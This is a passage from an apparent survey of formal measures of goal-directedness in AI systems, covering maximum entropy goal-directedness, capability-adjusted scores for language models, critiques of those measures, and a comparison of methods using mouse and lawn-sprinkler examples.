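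Orseau and colleagues at least compare goal-based descriptions with another kind of description. Without such a comparison, any system can be described as having a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that one can describe every system as acting optimally for some goal and some beliefs, though the description may be trivial. They also ask when such a description can make a behaviour the only optimal one, and the answer is whenever the behaviour involves no chance. A rock that always stays put meets that condition. McGregor and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they are studying what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and they leave open what a true agent would need.

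*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also drops the comparison of predictions, but it sets a stricter requirement, which covers the system's internal state as well as its behaviour. The internal state must change in a way that is consistent with rational beliefs about things the system can't see, and the system's actions must be optimal given those beliefs and a goal.

### Goal-directedness as a score

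MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They suppose that a system is pursuing some utility, predict its behavior with as few further assumptions as possible, and measure how much more accurate this prediction is than a random guess.

For each level of success, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. For a single decision, this policy has the form

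π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β·E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β·E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an action, and the sum runs over all the actions *d*′. The number β measures how reliably the system chooses well. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. If there are *k* actions, the score is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*)],

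where the average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also has the mouse going towards the cheese 80% of the time. This requires e^(2β) = 4, so β is about 0.69. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

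| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.69 |
| 0 | No limit, negative | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which always avoids the cheese, scores as high as one that always gets it because its behavior is just as predictable from its effect on the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score doesn't change if one doubles the utility or adds a constant to it, and it is always zero for a utility that the system can't affect.

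They tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid. The program starts in one corner and has to reach another, with a cliff along the edge between them and a wind that sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They calculated one score for the environment's actual reward and another for the utility, found with a neural network, that best predicted the program's behaviour.

| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
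|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Reaching a larger goal is easier, so success is weaker evidence that the program was trying. This explains most of the fall in the first column, though the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The second column stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the network found a utility that predicts worse than the actual reward. The search can get stuck, so the second column gives only a lower limit.

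The score for the actual reward is also surprisingly low when the program takes only 10% of its actions at random. This is probably because the predicted policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the program is as likely to act at random at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else.

### Directed towards what?

A system's score depends on the utility and the variables the researcher chooses. Any policy that never varies gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, because one can choose a utility that rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, and they choose target variables that leave out the actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead favours policies that are optimal for *sparse* rewards, which depend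 on only a few events. But if the system pursues something that the chosen variables leave out, its score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables screens off the decision from the target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. On the icy floor, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position, so the measure rates the mouse as at least as goal-directed towards the position as towards the cheese. The intervention test, by contrast, labels only the cheese as a utility. The theorem is still useful because a researcher looking for a distant goal can look for evidence of the nearer steps towards it.

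The mouse on ice and its clockwork copy both run right every time, which is the best choice there, so both get the maximum score of 0.69. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left in half the trials, tells the mouse, and fits a single β to all the trials, the real mouse switches sides and still scores 0.69, while the clockwork mouse scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending the measure in this way but leave it for future work. The extension would again require changing rules, which the measure was meant to avoid.

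Even to calculate the existing measure, the researcher needs a record of behaviour and also has to run other policies in the same environment to see what they achieve.

### Criticism and later measures

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix up the two. They define goal-directedness as

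(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same abilities − random performance).

Suppose one mouse always goes to the side where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. Another mouse always knows the right side but goes there only 80% of the time. Both mice score 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the model includes the cheese's location but not the smell. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the first mouse and 0.6/1 = 0.6 for the second. The hard part of applying this formula is finding out what a system is able to do.

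For language models, Everitt and colleagues estimated this from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure a block's height with some error. They first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height as a separate task, then used the result to calculate how tall its towers should have been. They tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most didn't make full use of their abilities. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

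Rajcic and Søgaard raise objections that apply even to a capable system. If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in the first case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is the highest score possible there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

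They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. A drawback of this reply is that the man digging for treasure that doesn't exist scores zero for finding treasure, although he obviously has a goal.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's other example, two mice can see each other's choices. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. They suggest studying a system in realistic simulations with many agents instead of trying to measure its goals.

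A more basic limit on inferring goals from behaviour is that many pairs of goal and world model fit the same behaviour equally well, so nobody can recover both without further assumptions (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). For example, a mouse that runs right may want the cheese and believe it's on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it's on the left. Richens and Everitt could recover an agent's causal model from its choices only because they took its utility as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives limits on how well anyone can predict its behaviour in a new environment from past behaviour alone.

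If what's missing is knowledge of the system's beliefs, one could look for them inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried this with a language model that had to find its way across a grid. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. This alone could mean that it pursued the goal less strongly or that the task was harder. The researchers then trained a separate program to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, which suggests that some of its bad moves were reasonable given an inaccurate map.

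Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a much simpler test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The language-model study read activity instead of weights, and it decoded the location of a goal the researchers had assigned rather than trying to discover an unknown goal.

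### What the three methods can tell apart

| Method | What the researcher needs | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Compagno and Zennaro, detecting agents | A causal graph that is known to be right | A person and a thermostat |
| Orseau and colleagues | A list of possible goals and device rules | An agent and a device with the same record |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A utility or target variables, and a way to run other policies | Pursuing an end and pursuing a means to it |

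All three methods give the same result for Mr Jones as for the timer that waters his lawn every morning. The sprinkler is always on, so it can't depend on the rain, and Compagno and Zennaro's method detects no agent in either case. With two actions and no inputs, Orseau and colleagues' calculation stays at 50% for both. Watering is the best choice on ordinary grass, so both get MacDermott and colleagues' maximum score of 0.69. No statistical method could distinguish Mr Jones from the timer using these records, because the two have the same structural causal model as long as the grass stays the same.

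A researcher who can't change a rule may still find a time when something else changed it. If a gardener re-sowed the lawn with the evergreen variety last spring, and Mr Jones knew about it, the watering records would show that he stopped, while the timer's records would show no change.
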